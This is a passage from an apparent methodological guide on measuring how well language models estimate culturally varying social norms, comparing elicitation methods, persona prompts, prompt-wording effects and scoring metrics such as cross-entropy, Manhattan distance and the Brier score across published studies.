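| The model's own verdict | "May the reply mention the hospital appointment?" | The gold label or a written rule |
| An estimate of a population | "What percentage of office workers in country B would accept this reply?" | The soft label |
| One person's answer | "You are an office worker in country B, aged 52. Do you accept this reply?" | That person's vote, or the soft label if the builder runs many such prompts |

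### Three ways to get a distribution

To compare a model with a soft label, the builder needs a share for each answer. There are three common ways to get one:

- Token probabilities: label the answers A and B, and read off the probability the model gives to each letter as the next piece of text.
- Repeated sampling: ask the same question many times and count the answers.
- Stated percentages: ask the model to write out the distribution, such as "accept 80%, reject 20%".

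Token probabilities and repeated sampling measure how the model itself answers, while stated percentages measure its estimate of how people answer. Repeated sampling adds noise, just as a small panel does. If a model answers "accept" with probability 0.80, the share in 30 runs will be off by about 0.06 on average. *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, a 2026 paper, treats each conversation as comparable to one survey respondent, but 30 runs of one model don't differ in age or experience as 30 people do. Few commercial services reveal token probabilities, so sampling is sometimes the only way to measure the model's own answers.

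Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, used a biased coin to show how much the method of getting a model's answer matters. They told models the probability of heads and asked for a flip. The models' token probabilities were far from the stated bias, but the models came much closer when they wrote out 30 flips or stated the probability.

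The researchers then asked models to match the opinions of groups such as Democrats or the people of one country. They measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the gaps between the model's share and the human share for each answer. On a yes-or-no question, this is the gap in the share of "yes".

| Model | Token probabilities | Sequence of 30 answers | Stated percentages |
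|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.550 | 0.278 | 0.229 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.455 | 0.318 | 0.291 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.495 | 0.328 | 0.244 |
| Anthropic's Opus | not reported | 0.325 | 0.226 |

Token probabilities did worse than giving every answer an equal share, which has an error of 0.363. They put most of the weight on one or two answers. A builder can flatten them by raising each to the power 1/T and rescaling. With T = 2.8, a probability of 0.98 becomes 0.80. Flattening cut GPT-4's error to 0.273, but Llama's only to 0.469.

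Meister and colleagues conclude that models can describe a distribution better than they can simulate it. Part of the difference is sampling noise, since 30 answers drawn from the true distribution miss it by 0.115 on average. If this noise is independent of the 0.229 error in GPT-4's stated percentages, the two combine to about 0.26. Noise would then explain roughly half of the difference in error between GPT-4's sequences and its stated percentages, but only about a quarter for Opus.

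Stated percentages have the opposite fault and are too evenly spread. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026), in *Speak vs. Know*, asked three models about countries in the World Values Survey. They measured spread on a scale from 0 (all the weight on one answer) to 1 (equal shares). People's answers averaged 0.77, the models' stated percentages 0.83 to 0.87, and their token probabilities 0.17 to 0.51. A flat estimate can look accurate by luck if a country's answers happen to be spread almost evenly, as Mongolia's are. With no country in the prompt, one model's stated percentages matched Mongolia better than all but one of 66 countries and regions, although its training data contained almost no Mongolian text.

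On 37% of the questions, the answer with the highest stated percentage wasn't the one with the highest token probability. Liu and colleagues treat this as a mismatch between a model's knowledge and its behavior. But to get token probabilities, they asked the model for one answer from "a typical respondent" in the country. If 80% of people in country A accept a disclosure, "accept" is a good answer for a typical respondent every time, so a token probability near 1 isn't necessarily an error. Their advice to report how often the two methods agree on the top answer is still useful, because an assistant may act on the answer with the second-highest stated percentage.

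Later work mostly favours stated percentages for estimating a population. In *BehaviorBench* (2026), most general-purpose models were more accurate when they stated a distribution than when the researchers sampled their answers. Models built to imitate human behaviour tended to be more accurate when sampled. One of them, Centaur-70B, ranked second on sampled answers and last on stated distributions. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026), a Llama model named 34 or 35 travel destinations when it stated a distribution, but only a few when it was repeatedly asked to choose one.

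### One respondent or a simulated population

In *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025) tested the same models both as individual respondents and as simulators of a population. They had 2,046 people, mostly Americans, judge 4,407 statements such as "Eighty percent of success is showing up". About 23 people rated each statement, saying whether they agreed with it and whether most other people would. The researchers asked 34 models the same two questions.

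A model answering as a respondent gets a consensus score for matching the majority's verdict and an awareness score for predicting it correctly. The overall score is √(consensus × awareness). Claude 3 Opus disagreed with the statement about showing up but correctly predicted that most people would agree, which raised its awareness score and lowered its consensus score. Twenty-four of the 34 models scored below the median person, and the best, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people. Awareness probably matters more for an assistant, because an assistant that knows a norm can respect it even when its own verdict differs.

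To simulate a population, the researchers treated a 90% probability of "yes" as 90% of imaginary people answering yes. They then scored each statement by the geometric mean of consensus and awareness. Consensus is now 2|p − 0.5|, where p is the share who agree, and awareness is the share who predict the majority correctly. In country A, consensus on the hospital disclosure is 0.60. If only nine of the 20 annotators expect most people to approve, awareness is 0.45 and the score is √(0.60 × 0.45) = 0.52.

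The best simulators' scores correlated with the human scores at only 0.41 to 0.43. Two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The full sample is more reliable than either half, and the Spearman-Brown correction puts its reliability at 2 × 0.60 / 1.60 = 0.75, so a perfect simulator would reach a correlation of about √0.75 = 0.87.

None of the models that did best as simulators (Falcon-180B, Flan-T5-XXL and Mixtral-8x7B) did best as a respondent. The low correlations may also reflect the method as much as the models. Nguyen and colleagues used token probabilities, which clustered near 0 and 1 for many models, and stated percentages might have produced a closer match. All the models date from 2024 or earlier.

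### Persona prompts

A persona prompt tells the model to answer as a person from a stated country or background, and it often produces a stereotype. When Meister and colleagues had models answer as Democrats, the simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats, and "very unlikely" 13% of the time, compared with 33%. Including the group's real answers to five other questions in the prompt greatly reduced this gap and improved accuracy for every model except GPT-3.5. A norm benchmark could similarly give the model country B's soft labels for five scenarios that aren't in the test, but it would then measure both what the model already knew and how well it extends survey data.

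Country personas have similar limits, so running a persona prompt 20 times can't replace 20 annotators. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found that models told to answer as a "typical person" gave answers close to those of Catholic Europe. Naming a country only partly recovered its values, and the answers varied much less than people's do. In *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) compared models with more than 700 people from China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. Naming the culture brought models closer to its members, but the simulated answers were still too uniform and resembled some subgroups more than others.

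### When the wording changes the answer

Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, asked five leading models of the time 180 opinion questions. They reversed the order of the answers, or asked for the text of an answer instead of its number, neither of which alters the meaning of the question. These changes often moved the models' answers by more than the standard deviation between countries in the human data, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

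They also had models judge pairs of job application letters written to express opposite cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. Asking for reasons before the rating significantly changed the models' preferences on three of six cultural dimensions, as did changing the model's role from hiring manager to job applicant or career coach.

Leaving out a neutral answer can create a preference. When GPT-4o had to choose whose lives to favour in pairs of countries, it ranked some nationalities above others. When it also had a neutral option, it chose that option every time. A builder should therefore give models the same options that annotators had, including any neutral one such as "it depends".

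Order effects can be large in small models. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reports that flipping the order of the answers for a model with 3.5 billion parameters caused an average shift of about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers corrected for this by flipping the order in half of the samples.

The language of the prompt can also change a model's answer, but not in a consistent direction. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) tested three models on personal dilemmas in ten countries. Using the local language moved Claude's advice towards collectivism and Gemini's towards individualism, and barely changed GPT-5.4's. Eriksson and colleagues tried local-language prompts on 30 of the everyday-norm scenarios in 16 of the 90 societies, and accuracy improved only modestly.

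Rankings of models may change less under these shifts than the scores do. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) gave 20 models everyday dilemmas with two legitimate options. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale as the role, topic or language changed, but the models kept broadly the same ranking. That is reassuring for anyone compiling a leaderboard, but it doesn't help a builder who wants to know whether a model's estimate for country B is close to 0.30.

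### A procedure for checking stability

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, offer a way to measure the problem. For each model and question, they calculate a noise-to-signal ratio:

(σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

σ_seed is the standard deviation across ten repeated runs, σ_prompt is the standard deviation across 30 versions of the prompt, and σ_culture is the spread between models' average answers. The ratio exceeded 1 for 49 of 117 pairs of model and question (42%). On whether homosexuality is justifiable, 25 of 29 reworded prompts gave a different rating from Claude Sonnet 4.6's original one.

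The ratio depends on which models the researchers include, because a perfectly ordinary amount of noise looks large if all the models happen to agree. For a norm benchmark, it makes more sense to divide by the surveyed gap between countries. The builder can collect the necessary answers as follows:

1. Write about five paraphrases of the question, including the exact wording annotators saw. Have native speakers confirm that they mean the same thing.
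2. Ask each version with the answers in both orders.
3. Run each prompt a few times at the temperature (the setting for randomness) that the assistant will use.
4. Count refusals separately. A model that always refuses isn't perfectly stable, and rewording the question to avoid refusals may change what it measures.
5. Average the estimates, and publish their spread and the effect of order beside the score.

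A builder on a tight budget should cut repeated runs before cutting reordered options. Didenko and colleagues cite an experiment in which swapping the options in half of the runs raised GPT-4's agreement with people from 60.9% to 62.5%, and ChatGPT's from 55.6% to 58.7%, at no extra cost. In another analysis they cite, increasing the runs from one to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Repeated runs also shouldn't be counted as extra scenarios. If a model answers each scenario the same way 30 times, treating the runs as independent makes the standard error about 5.5 times too small.

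Suppose a model gives these estimates of how many people in country B accept the hospital disclosure:

| Paraphrase | "Accept" listed first | "Reject" listed first | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| 3 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| 5 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.30 |

The overall estimate is 0.34, compared with a surveyed share of 0.30. Estimates have a standard deviation of 0.04 across paraphrases and shift by 0.12 when the order of the answers changes. A developer who used only the second paraphrase could report an error of 0.16 or no error, depending on which answer came first.

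To estimate the gap between countries A and B, the builder should use the same ten prompts for both and subtract one country's estimate from the other's for each prompt. If listing "accept" first raises both estimates by the same amount, the subtraction removes that effect.

### Picking the right answer and writing the wrong one

Even if a model chooses consistently between two options, its choice may not match the advice it writes. *The Culture Within* (Arif, Danisman and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 9,261 scenarios from 75 countries. In one, a guest at a birthday party in Indonesia hands the host a wrapped present, and the local norm is to open it later. Three models either chose between two responses or wrote their own advice. Two other language models graded the written advice against the documented norm.

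| Share of answers that fit the norm | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen 3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice, no country named | 69.9% | 77.8% | 75.9% |
| Choice, country named | 75.6% | 83.7% | 87.3% |
| Written answer, no country named | 43.7% | 40.4% | 51.9% |
| Written answer, country named | 58.2% | 63.2% | 74.5% |

In 17 to 27% of scenarios where the country was named, the models chose the right response but wrote an answer that didn't fully fit the norm. Many of the answers that graders marked as partly fitting left out the expected behaviour or offered it as optional, rather than contradicting the norm.

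Guessing may explain much of the difference between the formats. If a model can identify the norm in a share k of scenarios and guesses at random in the rest, it chooses correctly in k + (1 − k)/2 of them. Solving for k gives 51%, 67% and 75% for the three models, close to their written scores of 58%, 63% and 75%. Real models don't guess at random, but the calculation shows how a two-option test can make a model look more capable than its written advice does.

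Choice scores also understate the effect of context. Naming the country raised them by 6 to 11 points, compared with 15 to 23 points for written answers. When the prompt didn't name a country, written answers fitted the norms of five English-speaking countries 22 to 26 points more often than those of the other 70, so omitting the country doesn't make a prompt neutral.

Stating the norm in the prompt helped, but less when the norm conflicted with what the model would otherwise have written. In those cases, the models followed a correct norm about 85% of the time if the prompt named the country and 62–67% of the time if it didn't. The two figures cover different scenarios, because naming the country already corrects some answers. On matched scenarios outside the English-speaking countries, naming the country raised the rate from 61–67% to 88–92%. So a user who accurately describes a local custom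 may still get advice that ignores it if they don't say where they are.

However, following a stated norm is weak evidence of cultural knowledge. When the prompt named the country but stated a false norm that contradicted a model's earlier correct answer, Llama still adopted the false norm 74% of the time, Gemma 77% and Qwen 49%. When the prompt attributed the false norm to a guide to local customs, only 5 to 8% of the models' answers still matched the real norm.

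Arif and colleagues tested fairly small models, so the exact rates may not hold for the strongest ones, but the risk for benchmarks doesn't depend on those rates. In the hospital scenario, a model could correctly choose "leave out the appointment" from two options and still write "She's at the hospital today" when drafting the email. Builders of a multiple-choice benchmark should report the score models get without the country as a baseline. They should also have models write full replies to a random sample of the same scenarios before claiming anything about how an assistant will behave.

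## Scoring a model against a distribution of judgments

Suppose 80% of people surveyed in country A accept the hospital disclosure. One model estimates 55%, and another estimates 99%. Both correctly predict the majority view, but which estimate is closer depends on the metric.

### Five metrics on one scenario

Both models therefore get a perfect score on majority accuracy. The other metrics compare the soft label p with the model's estimate q. In the table, the sums run over the answers k, and y is a single vote (1 for accept, 0 for reject).

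| Metric | Formula for one scenario | Estimate 0.55 | Estimate 0.80 | Estimate 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority accuracy | 1 if the top answers match | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Cross-entropy | −Σ p_k ln q_k | 0.638 | 0.500 | 0.929 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | Σ p_k ln(p_k / q_k) | 0.138 | 0 | 0.429 |
| Manhattan distance | Σ \|p_k − q_k\| | 0.50 | 0 | 0.38 |
| Brier score | average of (q − y)² over the votes | 0.223 | 0.160 | 0.196 |

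Lower scores are better on every measure except majority accuracy. Manhattan distance adds up the gaps for each answer, so an estimate that is off by 25 percentage points on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50. Some researchers also sum the Brier score over both answers, which doubles it.

The estimate of 0.55 scores better than 0.99 on cross-entropy but worse on Manhattan distance and the Brier score. Cross-entropy averages −ln of the probability the model gave each annotator's answer. The second model gave "reject" a probability of only 0.01, so the value for each of the four annotators who rejected the disclosure is 4.6, compared with 0.8 under the first model.

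The more useful ranking depends on what the estimate is for. An assistant that relied on the estimate of 0.99 would treat mentioning the hospital as almost risk-free, although one person in five objects. In a report on public opinion, an estimate that is 19 points off is better than one that is 25 points off.

No metric can correct for an answer key that pools the two countries' votes. An estimate of 0.55 has a Manhattan distance of 0 from the pooled votes but 0.50 from each country's own soft label.

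### Why contested scenarios raise cross-entropy

Even a perfect estimate has a cross-entropy above zero when people disagree. The lowest possible value is the entropy of the votes, −Σ p_k ln p_k, which is 0 for a unanimous scenario, 0.500 for the disclosure in country A, 0.611 in country B and 0.693 for an even split. A model that estimates 0.58 for country A is off by 22 percentage points but scores 0.609, slightly better than the 0.611 that a perfect estimate scores for country B.

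A builder therefore shouldn't compare raw cross-entropy between countries, or between easy and contested scenarios. Kullback–Leibler divergence subtracts the entropy, so a perfect estimate always scores 0. This doesn't change how models rank on the same scenarios, because the amount subtracted is the same for every model.

Cross-entropy also becomes infinite if a model gives zero probability to an answer somebody chose. Software usually replaces the zero with a tiny number, and that number can determine the score. If 90% of people accept an act and a model estimates 100%, a minimum probability of 10⁻¹² gives a cross-entropy of 2.76, while a minimum of 0.001 gives 0.69. Models that state whole percentages can easily answer "100%", so the builder should fix this minimum in advance and publish it.

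### Distances on a rating scale

If annotators rate the disclosure from 1 to 5, mistaking a 4 for a 5 is a smaller error than mistaking it for a 1. Manhattan distance treats both errors alike. Wasserstein distance multiplies each share that has to move by the number of points it moves, and takes the cheapest way to turn one distribution into the other. On a scale with K points, it is

W = Σ |F_p(k) − F_q(k)|, for k from 1 to K − 1

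where F(k) is the share of people who give a rating of k or lower. Suppose the 20 annotators in country A give these ratings, and two models each misplace a fifth of them:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Manhattan | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | | |
| First model | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Second model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

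The second model's prediction shifts a fifth of the annotators from mild approval to total rejection, and only Wasserstein distance gives it a larger penalty than the first model. Leonardelli and colleagues used this metric for the sarcasm and paraphrase ratings in their 2025 competition, and Manhattan distance for the two tasks without a rating scale.

A simpler approach is to measure the distance from the most common rating, but this discards the disagreement. In *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?*, Galarnyk, Shah and colleagues (2025) asked 11 models how many people would agree with each of 400 rules of thumb about social conduct. The five options ran from under 1% to over 90%, and 50 Americans had already answered the same question about each rule. The score was the number of steps between the model's answer and the most common human answer.

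The researchers acknowledge that this overlooks variation among annotators. Ties make the problem worse, because the metric averages the tied options. If half of the annotators choose the lowest option and half the highest, a model gets a perfect score for the middle option, which nobody chose. Krippendorff's alpha among the human annotators was only −0.032, so a model that gave every rule the same popular answer might score quite well. Its score would be a useful baseline to publish.

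### What small panels reward

The examples so far treat the soft label as the true share. With few annotators, the label can be far from the true share, and some metrics then give the best score to a wrong estimate. A metric is proper if the true share gets the best score on average over all the annotator panels the builder might have drawn. Cross-entropy and the Brier score are proper, but Manhattan distance isn't.

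The difference is clearest with one annotator per scenario. This is a real situation, since most of the 292,000 rules in the dataset that Galarnyk and colleagues drew on have a single annotator. Suppose 60% of a population accepts an act. The one annotator accepts it with probability 0.6, and the soft label is then 1. Otherwise it is 0. The average scores for an estimate q are:

- Manhattan distance: 0.6 × 2(1 − q) + 0.4 × 2q = 1.2 − 0.4q
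- Cross-entropy: −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q)
- Brier score: 0.6(1 − q)² + 0.4q² = (q − 0.6)² + 0.24

| Estimate | Manhattan distance | Cross-entropy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.693 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.96 | 0.673 | 0.24 |
| 0.9 | 0.84 | 0.984 | 0.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | infinite | 0.40 |

Manhattan distance keeps falling as the model's estimate of the share of people who accept the act rises, so it is lowest when the model predicts that everyone does. The other two metrics are lowest when the estimate equals the true share. A developer who tuned a model to reduce Manhattan distance on such data would train it to ignore minority judgments.

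The best estimate under Manhattan distance is the median of the shares that panels of a given size would produce. Three random annotators from country A all accept the disclosure 51% of the time, so the best estimate is 1.0, although the true share is 0.8. With five annotators from country B, the best estimate is 0.2, although the true share is 0.3. With 20 annotators, the best estimate equals the true share in both countries. The benefit of exaggerating also shrinks quickly as panels grow. With three annotators from country A, an estimate of 1.0 has an average distance of 0.400, compared with 0.410 for the true share.

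Wasserstein distance has the same weakness. Squaring each difference F_p(k) − F_q(k) before adding them gives the ranked probability score, which is proper.

A proper metric ensures only that no estimate scores better on average than the true share. Two proper metrics can rank two wrong estimates differently, as cross-entropy and the Brier score do with 0.55 and 0.99.

### The case for Manhattan distance

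Researchers who study disagreement have been moving towards Manhattan distance, largely because of *Soft metrics for evaluation with disagreements* (Rizzi, Leonardelli and colleagues, 2024). The paper lists properties that a metric should have and checks four candidates on yes-or-no labels: cross-entropy, Manhattan distance, Euclidean distance (the square root of the summed squared gaps) and Jensen–Shannon divergence (the average Kullback–Leibler divergence of the two distributions from their midpoint).

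Critics' strongest argument against cross-entropy is that equal errors should get equal penalties. If the true share is 0.9, an estimate of 1.0 is 10 points off and an estimate of 0.7 is 20 points off. Yet cross-entropy penalizes the closer estimate more, scoring it 2.76 compared with 0.44 for the other. Critics also object that perfect estimates get different scores, 0.693 for an even split and 0.325 for a 90–10 split.

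Using Kullback–Leibler divergence removes the second objection. The first is a matter of judgment, since an estimate of 1.0 leaves no probability for the dissenting tenth, and a benchmark builder may want to penalize that more than an ordinary error. The other items on the list matter less. For example, one requires a metric to give the same score if the human and model distributions are swapped, but a benchmark never needs to swap them.

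Rizzi and colleagues say Manhattan distance has every property on the list for yes-or-no labels, but it lacks the one they call transitivity. That property requires that if one prediction is closer to the truth than another, the two predictions are closer to each other than the worse one is to the truth. If the true share is 0.5 and the predictions are 0.7 and 0.1, they are 0.6 apart, but the worse one is only 0.4 from the truth. Rizzi and colleagues also don't consider whether the metrics are proper, so they miss the main argument for cross-entropy.

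Rescoring the four datasets of a 2023 competition with Manhattan distance instead of cross-entropy changed the rank of 79% of the teams, by about two places on average. Replacing Manhattan with Euclidean distance changed the rank of only 2%. On yes-or-no labels, these two distances differ only by a constant factor, which shouldn't affect rank, so the few changes probably come from rounding or ties.

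Rizzi and colleagues themselves point out a further drawback of Manhattan distance when there are more than two answers. Suppose the shares of people choosing four options are 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. One model predicts 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4, and another predicts 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.4. Both predictions are 0.8 away from the human distribution, although only the first model gives the most popular option the highest probability. They conclude that neither Manhattan nor Euclidean distance gives a fair comparison in such cases.

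For a norm benchmark with 20 or more annotators per scenario, Manhattan distance is a reasonable headline figure because it is easy to interpret. With only a few annotators, the Brier score is safer because it is proper, is always finite, and penalises an error of a given size equally whatever the true share is.

### Testing metrics against human preference

Lists of desirable properties don't show whether people prefer the predictions that a metric favours. Kurniawan, Mistica and colleagues tested this with practising lawyers in *Training and Evaluating with Human Label Variation* (2025). The dataset contained about 11,000 descriptions of legal problems from people seeking free help in Australia. An average of 5.5 lawyers marked which of 33 areas of law applied to each description, and they often disagreed.

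The researchers trained 25 usable systems to predict those votes and sampled about 28 descriptions for each. Lawyers first labelled a description themselves, then saw the human distribution and the system's prediction in random order and chose the more accurate one, both, or neither. The researchers then calculated how well each metric's scores correlated with how often lawyers chose each system's predictions.

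| Metric | Correlation with lawyers' choices |
|---|---|
| Jensen–Shannon divergence (reversed, so higher is better) | 0.692 |
| Soft micro F1 | 0.611 |
| Micro F1 on majority labels | 0.442 |
| Macro F1 on majority labels | 0.318 |
| Soft macro F1 | 0.291 |
| Entropy correlation | −0.196 |

Only the first two correlations were statistically significant. Micro F1 combines all the labels into one score, while macro F1 averages a separate score for each area of law. Entropy correlation measures whether a system's uncertainty is higher on the items that people disagree about more, and on this evidence it predicts experts' preferences poorly.

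The researchers who proposed soft micro F1 claim in their abstract that it correlates best with human preference, but Jensen–Shannon divergence has the higher correlation. Twenty-five systems are too few to reliably tell which metric is better, since the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.61 runs from about 0.28 to 0.81.

The study didn't test Manhattan distance by name. But when each annotator picks one answer, soft micro F1 becomes what Kurniawan and colleagues call soft accuracy:

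Σ min(p_k, q_k) = 1 − (Manhattan distance) / 2

So the result indirectly supports Manhattan distance. Soft accuracy is also easier to read than Jensen–Shannon divergence, which bunches scores near the top. For country A, an estimate of 0.55 has a soft accuracy of 0.75 but a reversed Jensen–Shannon score of 0.95. For this reason, the researchers recommend publishing both and relying on soft micro F1 for nontechnical audiences.

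They left out cross-entropy because they expected it to track one of the metrics they tested. Rizzi and colleagues found that replacing cross-entropy with Jensen–Shannon divergence changed the rank of 75% of the teams in the 2023 competition, which casts doubt on that expectation. The lawyers' preferences also come from one private dataset about expert classification, so nobody yet knows which metric best matches what people want from estimates of social norms.

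### PACT

The Personal-Preference and Cultural-Norm Trade-off benchmark, or PACT, shows how much the choice of metric can hide. Borah and colleagues built scenarios in which a local custom conflicts with a personal preference. At a communal meal in Nepal, for instance, a guest can either wait for the host to serve them or take food when ready. They took the customs from existing datasets and used GPT-4o to write the competing preferences.

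The 200 people in the human study came from Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States. Each judged seven of 63 scenarios, giving both their own view and what they thought most people would consider appropriate. The researchers report 4,098 valid judgments. Two judgments per scenario would total only 2,800, so the figure may include answers to other questions, such as how important the custom was.

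The gap between the two answers was widest in Brazil, where participants chose the personal preference 42.1% of the time for themselves but 30.0% of the time when judging what was appropriate. In South Africa, the figures were 33.9% and 41.1%. In one scenario set in Brazil, 20% said they would accept a host's coffee late in the day, while 80% thought accepting was appropriate.

Participants agreed least about their own country. The researchers measured agreement as the share of a group that chose the more common answer:

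| Scenario set in | Would follow the custom | Consider following it appropriate | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participant's own country | 66.0% | 69.3% | 80–81% |
| A nearby country | 74.5% | 77.7% | 89–91% |
| A distant country | 79.3% | 73.9% | 88–89% |

Borah and colleagues suggest that people see more variety in their own society and interpret unfamiliar ones through simpler ideas. Outsiders' agreement may instead come from the published instructions, which describe choice A as the one that follows the local expectation. If participants could tell which option that was, someone who knew nothing about Nepal could pick it. Either way, a builder shouldn't take agreement among outsiders as evidence that a norm is settled.

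The agreement figures are also probably too high. Each scenario had about 22 participants, or four or five per country if they were spread evenly. In an evenly split country, a random panel of five will show 69% agreement on average.

Six models answered the same questions, GPT-5.4-mini and five open models with 4 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-5.4-mini matched the human majority best on both questions taken together. The shares of answers that favoured the personal preference show what this leaves out:

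| | What they would do | What is appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| People (inferred from the published errors) | 27.4% | 24.9% |
| DeepSeek | 38.6% | 17.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 13.6% | 9.7% |
| Llama | 24.4% | 9.7% |
| Mistral | 42.6% | 8.5% |
| OLMo | 64.8% | 43.2% |
| Qwen | 11.4% | 3.4% |

Qwen almost never rated the personal preference as appropriate, but it matched human majorities well because most majorities favoured the custom. On average, the models' answers to the two questions differed by 17 percentage points, while people's answers differed by less than three.

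The published "rate alignment" errors appear to be calculated from these overall shares. Llama's error on the first question is 0.030, the difference between 27.4% and 24.4%, and the other five models' errors fit the same human figure. Llama gave only one yes-or-no answer per scenario here, so its average error on individual scenarios must be much larger wherever people disagree. Errors in opposite directions cancel out, as with the pooled votes from countries A and B, so a model could get a perfect score by favouring the personal preference in the wrong 27% of scenarios.

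To test whether models know which scenarios divide people, the researchers prompted each model with 20 personas per scenario. If h is the share of people who follow the custom and m is the share of personas who do, they compared

u = max(h, 1 − h) with v = max(m, 1 − m)

across the scenarios. The best correlation was only 0.24, for GPT-5.4-mini. So the models could match majorities without their answers varying more where people disagreed more.

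The metric ignores which side the majority is on. In country A, where u is 0.80, a model whose personas accept the hospital disclosure 20% of the time gets the same v as one whose personas accept it 80% of the time. Because the human panels are small, even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. The 0.24 result applies only to persona prompts, and the same models might have done better by stating percentages.

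The researchers also found that people were most willing to break a custom at home. But on the full benchmark, the models allowed it least when the person was in their own country, and more when the person was visiting from abroad. Average scores would not show this difference, so a builder should report results separately for insiders and visitors.

### Scores by level of agreement

A single average also hides whether a model fails on settled norms or only on contested ones. *Measuring Physical-World Privacy Awareness of Large Language Models* separates the two by grouping items according to how much its five raters disagreed. For 108 possible actions by a robot, rated from 1 (most inappropriate) to 5 (most appropriate), it reports the average distance from the mean human rating:

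| | All 108 | Variance under 0.5 (77 items) | 0.5 to 1.0 (26 items) | 1.0 or more (5 items) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average human rater | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1.28 | 1.16 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 1.38 | 1.37 | 1.38 | 1.55 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.46 | 1.23 | 1.98 | 2.15 |

The human row is needed to interpret the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash is further off on the middle group than on the first, but so are people. Its error of 1.16 on the items where raters largely agreed is more serious, at more than twice the human figure. GPT-5 has a similar overall error but does worse than Flash on those items and better on the middle group. The last column covers only five items, too few to support a ranking.

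The human errors are slightly too low if each rater's own score counted towards the mean. Comparing each rater with the other four would multiply these errors by 5/4, raising the overall error from 0.61 to 0.76. A builder should use this stricter comparison, since the mean doesn't include the model's answer.

The same benchmark asks models to choose between two actions in emergencies where privacy conflicts with safety. All 11 models in the published breakdown scored 100% where the raters were unanimous. Where one of the five dissented, scores ranged from 83% to 100%. The percentages fit a group of only 18 items, so the gap between 83% and 89% is a single item. (Two of the paper's tables label accuracy as an average error, and a reader who trusted the labels would rank the models backwards.)

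For yes-or-no votes, the builder can group scenarios by the size of the majority. The four versions of the hospital reply, judged in two countries, give eight soft labels. Suppose a model ignores the country and always gives the pooled share, such as 0.55 for the original reply:

| Size of majority | Soft labels | Majority accuracy | Average Manhattan distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 4 | 100% | 0.11 |
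| 70 to 89% | 3 | 67% | 0.40 |
| Under 70% | 1 | 100% | 0.25 |
| All | 8 | 88% | 0.24 |

A model that does not account for the difference between the countries gets 88% majority accuracy. The breakdown shows that its only wrong majority prediction and its largest errors are in the middle group, which contains the original reply in both countries.

With small panels, the groups are unreliable because some contested scenarios look unanimous by chance. The same votes also serve as the answer key, which makes models look too cautious on the "unanimous" group. If a scenario has enough annotators, the builder can use half of the votes to assign it to a group and the other half to score the model.

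## Scoring knowledge of differences between societies

A model's estimates can be close to the survey in every society and still be wrong about how the societies differ. Suppose people in three societies rate a behaviour from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5 (extremely appropriate), and four models estimate the average rating in each:

| | Society 1 | Society 2 | Society 3 | Average error | Compression | Correlation | Level offset |
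|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | | | | |
| Model A | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.07 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Model B | 0.9 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.20 | 0.5 | −1 | 0 |
| Model C | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.13 | 0 | undefined | 0 |
| Model D | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 | −0.5 |

Model B is never off by more than 0.3 points, yet it puts the societies in reverse order. Model C ignores the society altogether and still has a smaller error than B. Model D has the largest error, although it gets every difference exactly right. The last three columns show what the average error hides:

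- Compression is the standard deviation of the estimates across societies, divided by the standard deviation of the surveyed averages. Below 1, the model underestimates the differences.
- The cross-society correlation shows whether the model gives higher estimates for the societies that are in fact more permissive.
- The level offset is the average of the estimate minus the surveyed rating. A negative offset means that the model rates behaviour as less acceptable than people do.

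*Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* found that norms differ much more between situations than between societies. A model can therefore predict each society's norms with little error using only what people everywhere approve of.

Combining scenarios before calculating the correlation hides the problem again. Suppose the three societies rate a second behaviour −1.8, −2.0 and −2.2, and model B estimates −2.1, −2.0 and −1.9. The correlation over all six pairs is 0.99, although B ranks the societies in reverse order on both behaviours. *EvalMORAAL* (2025) reports a correlation of about 0.90 with the World Values Survey in a study of 23 moral topics in 64 countries. If that figure combines all the topics, much of it could come from predicting which acts people condemn everywhere.

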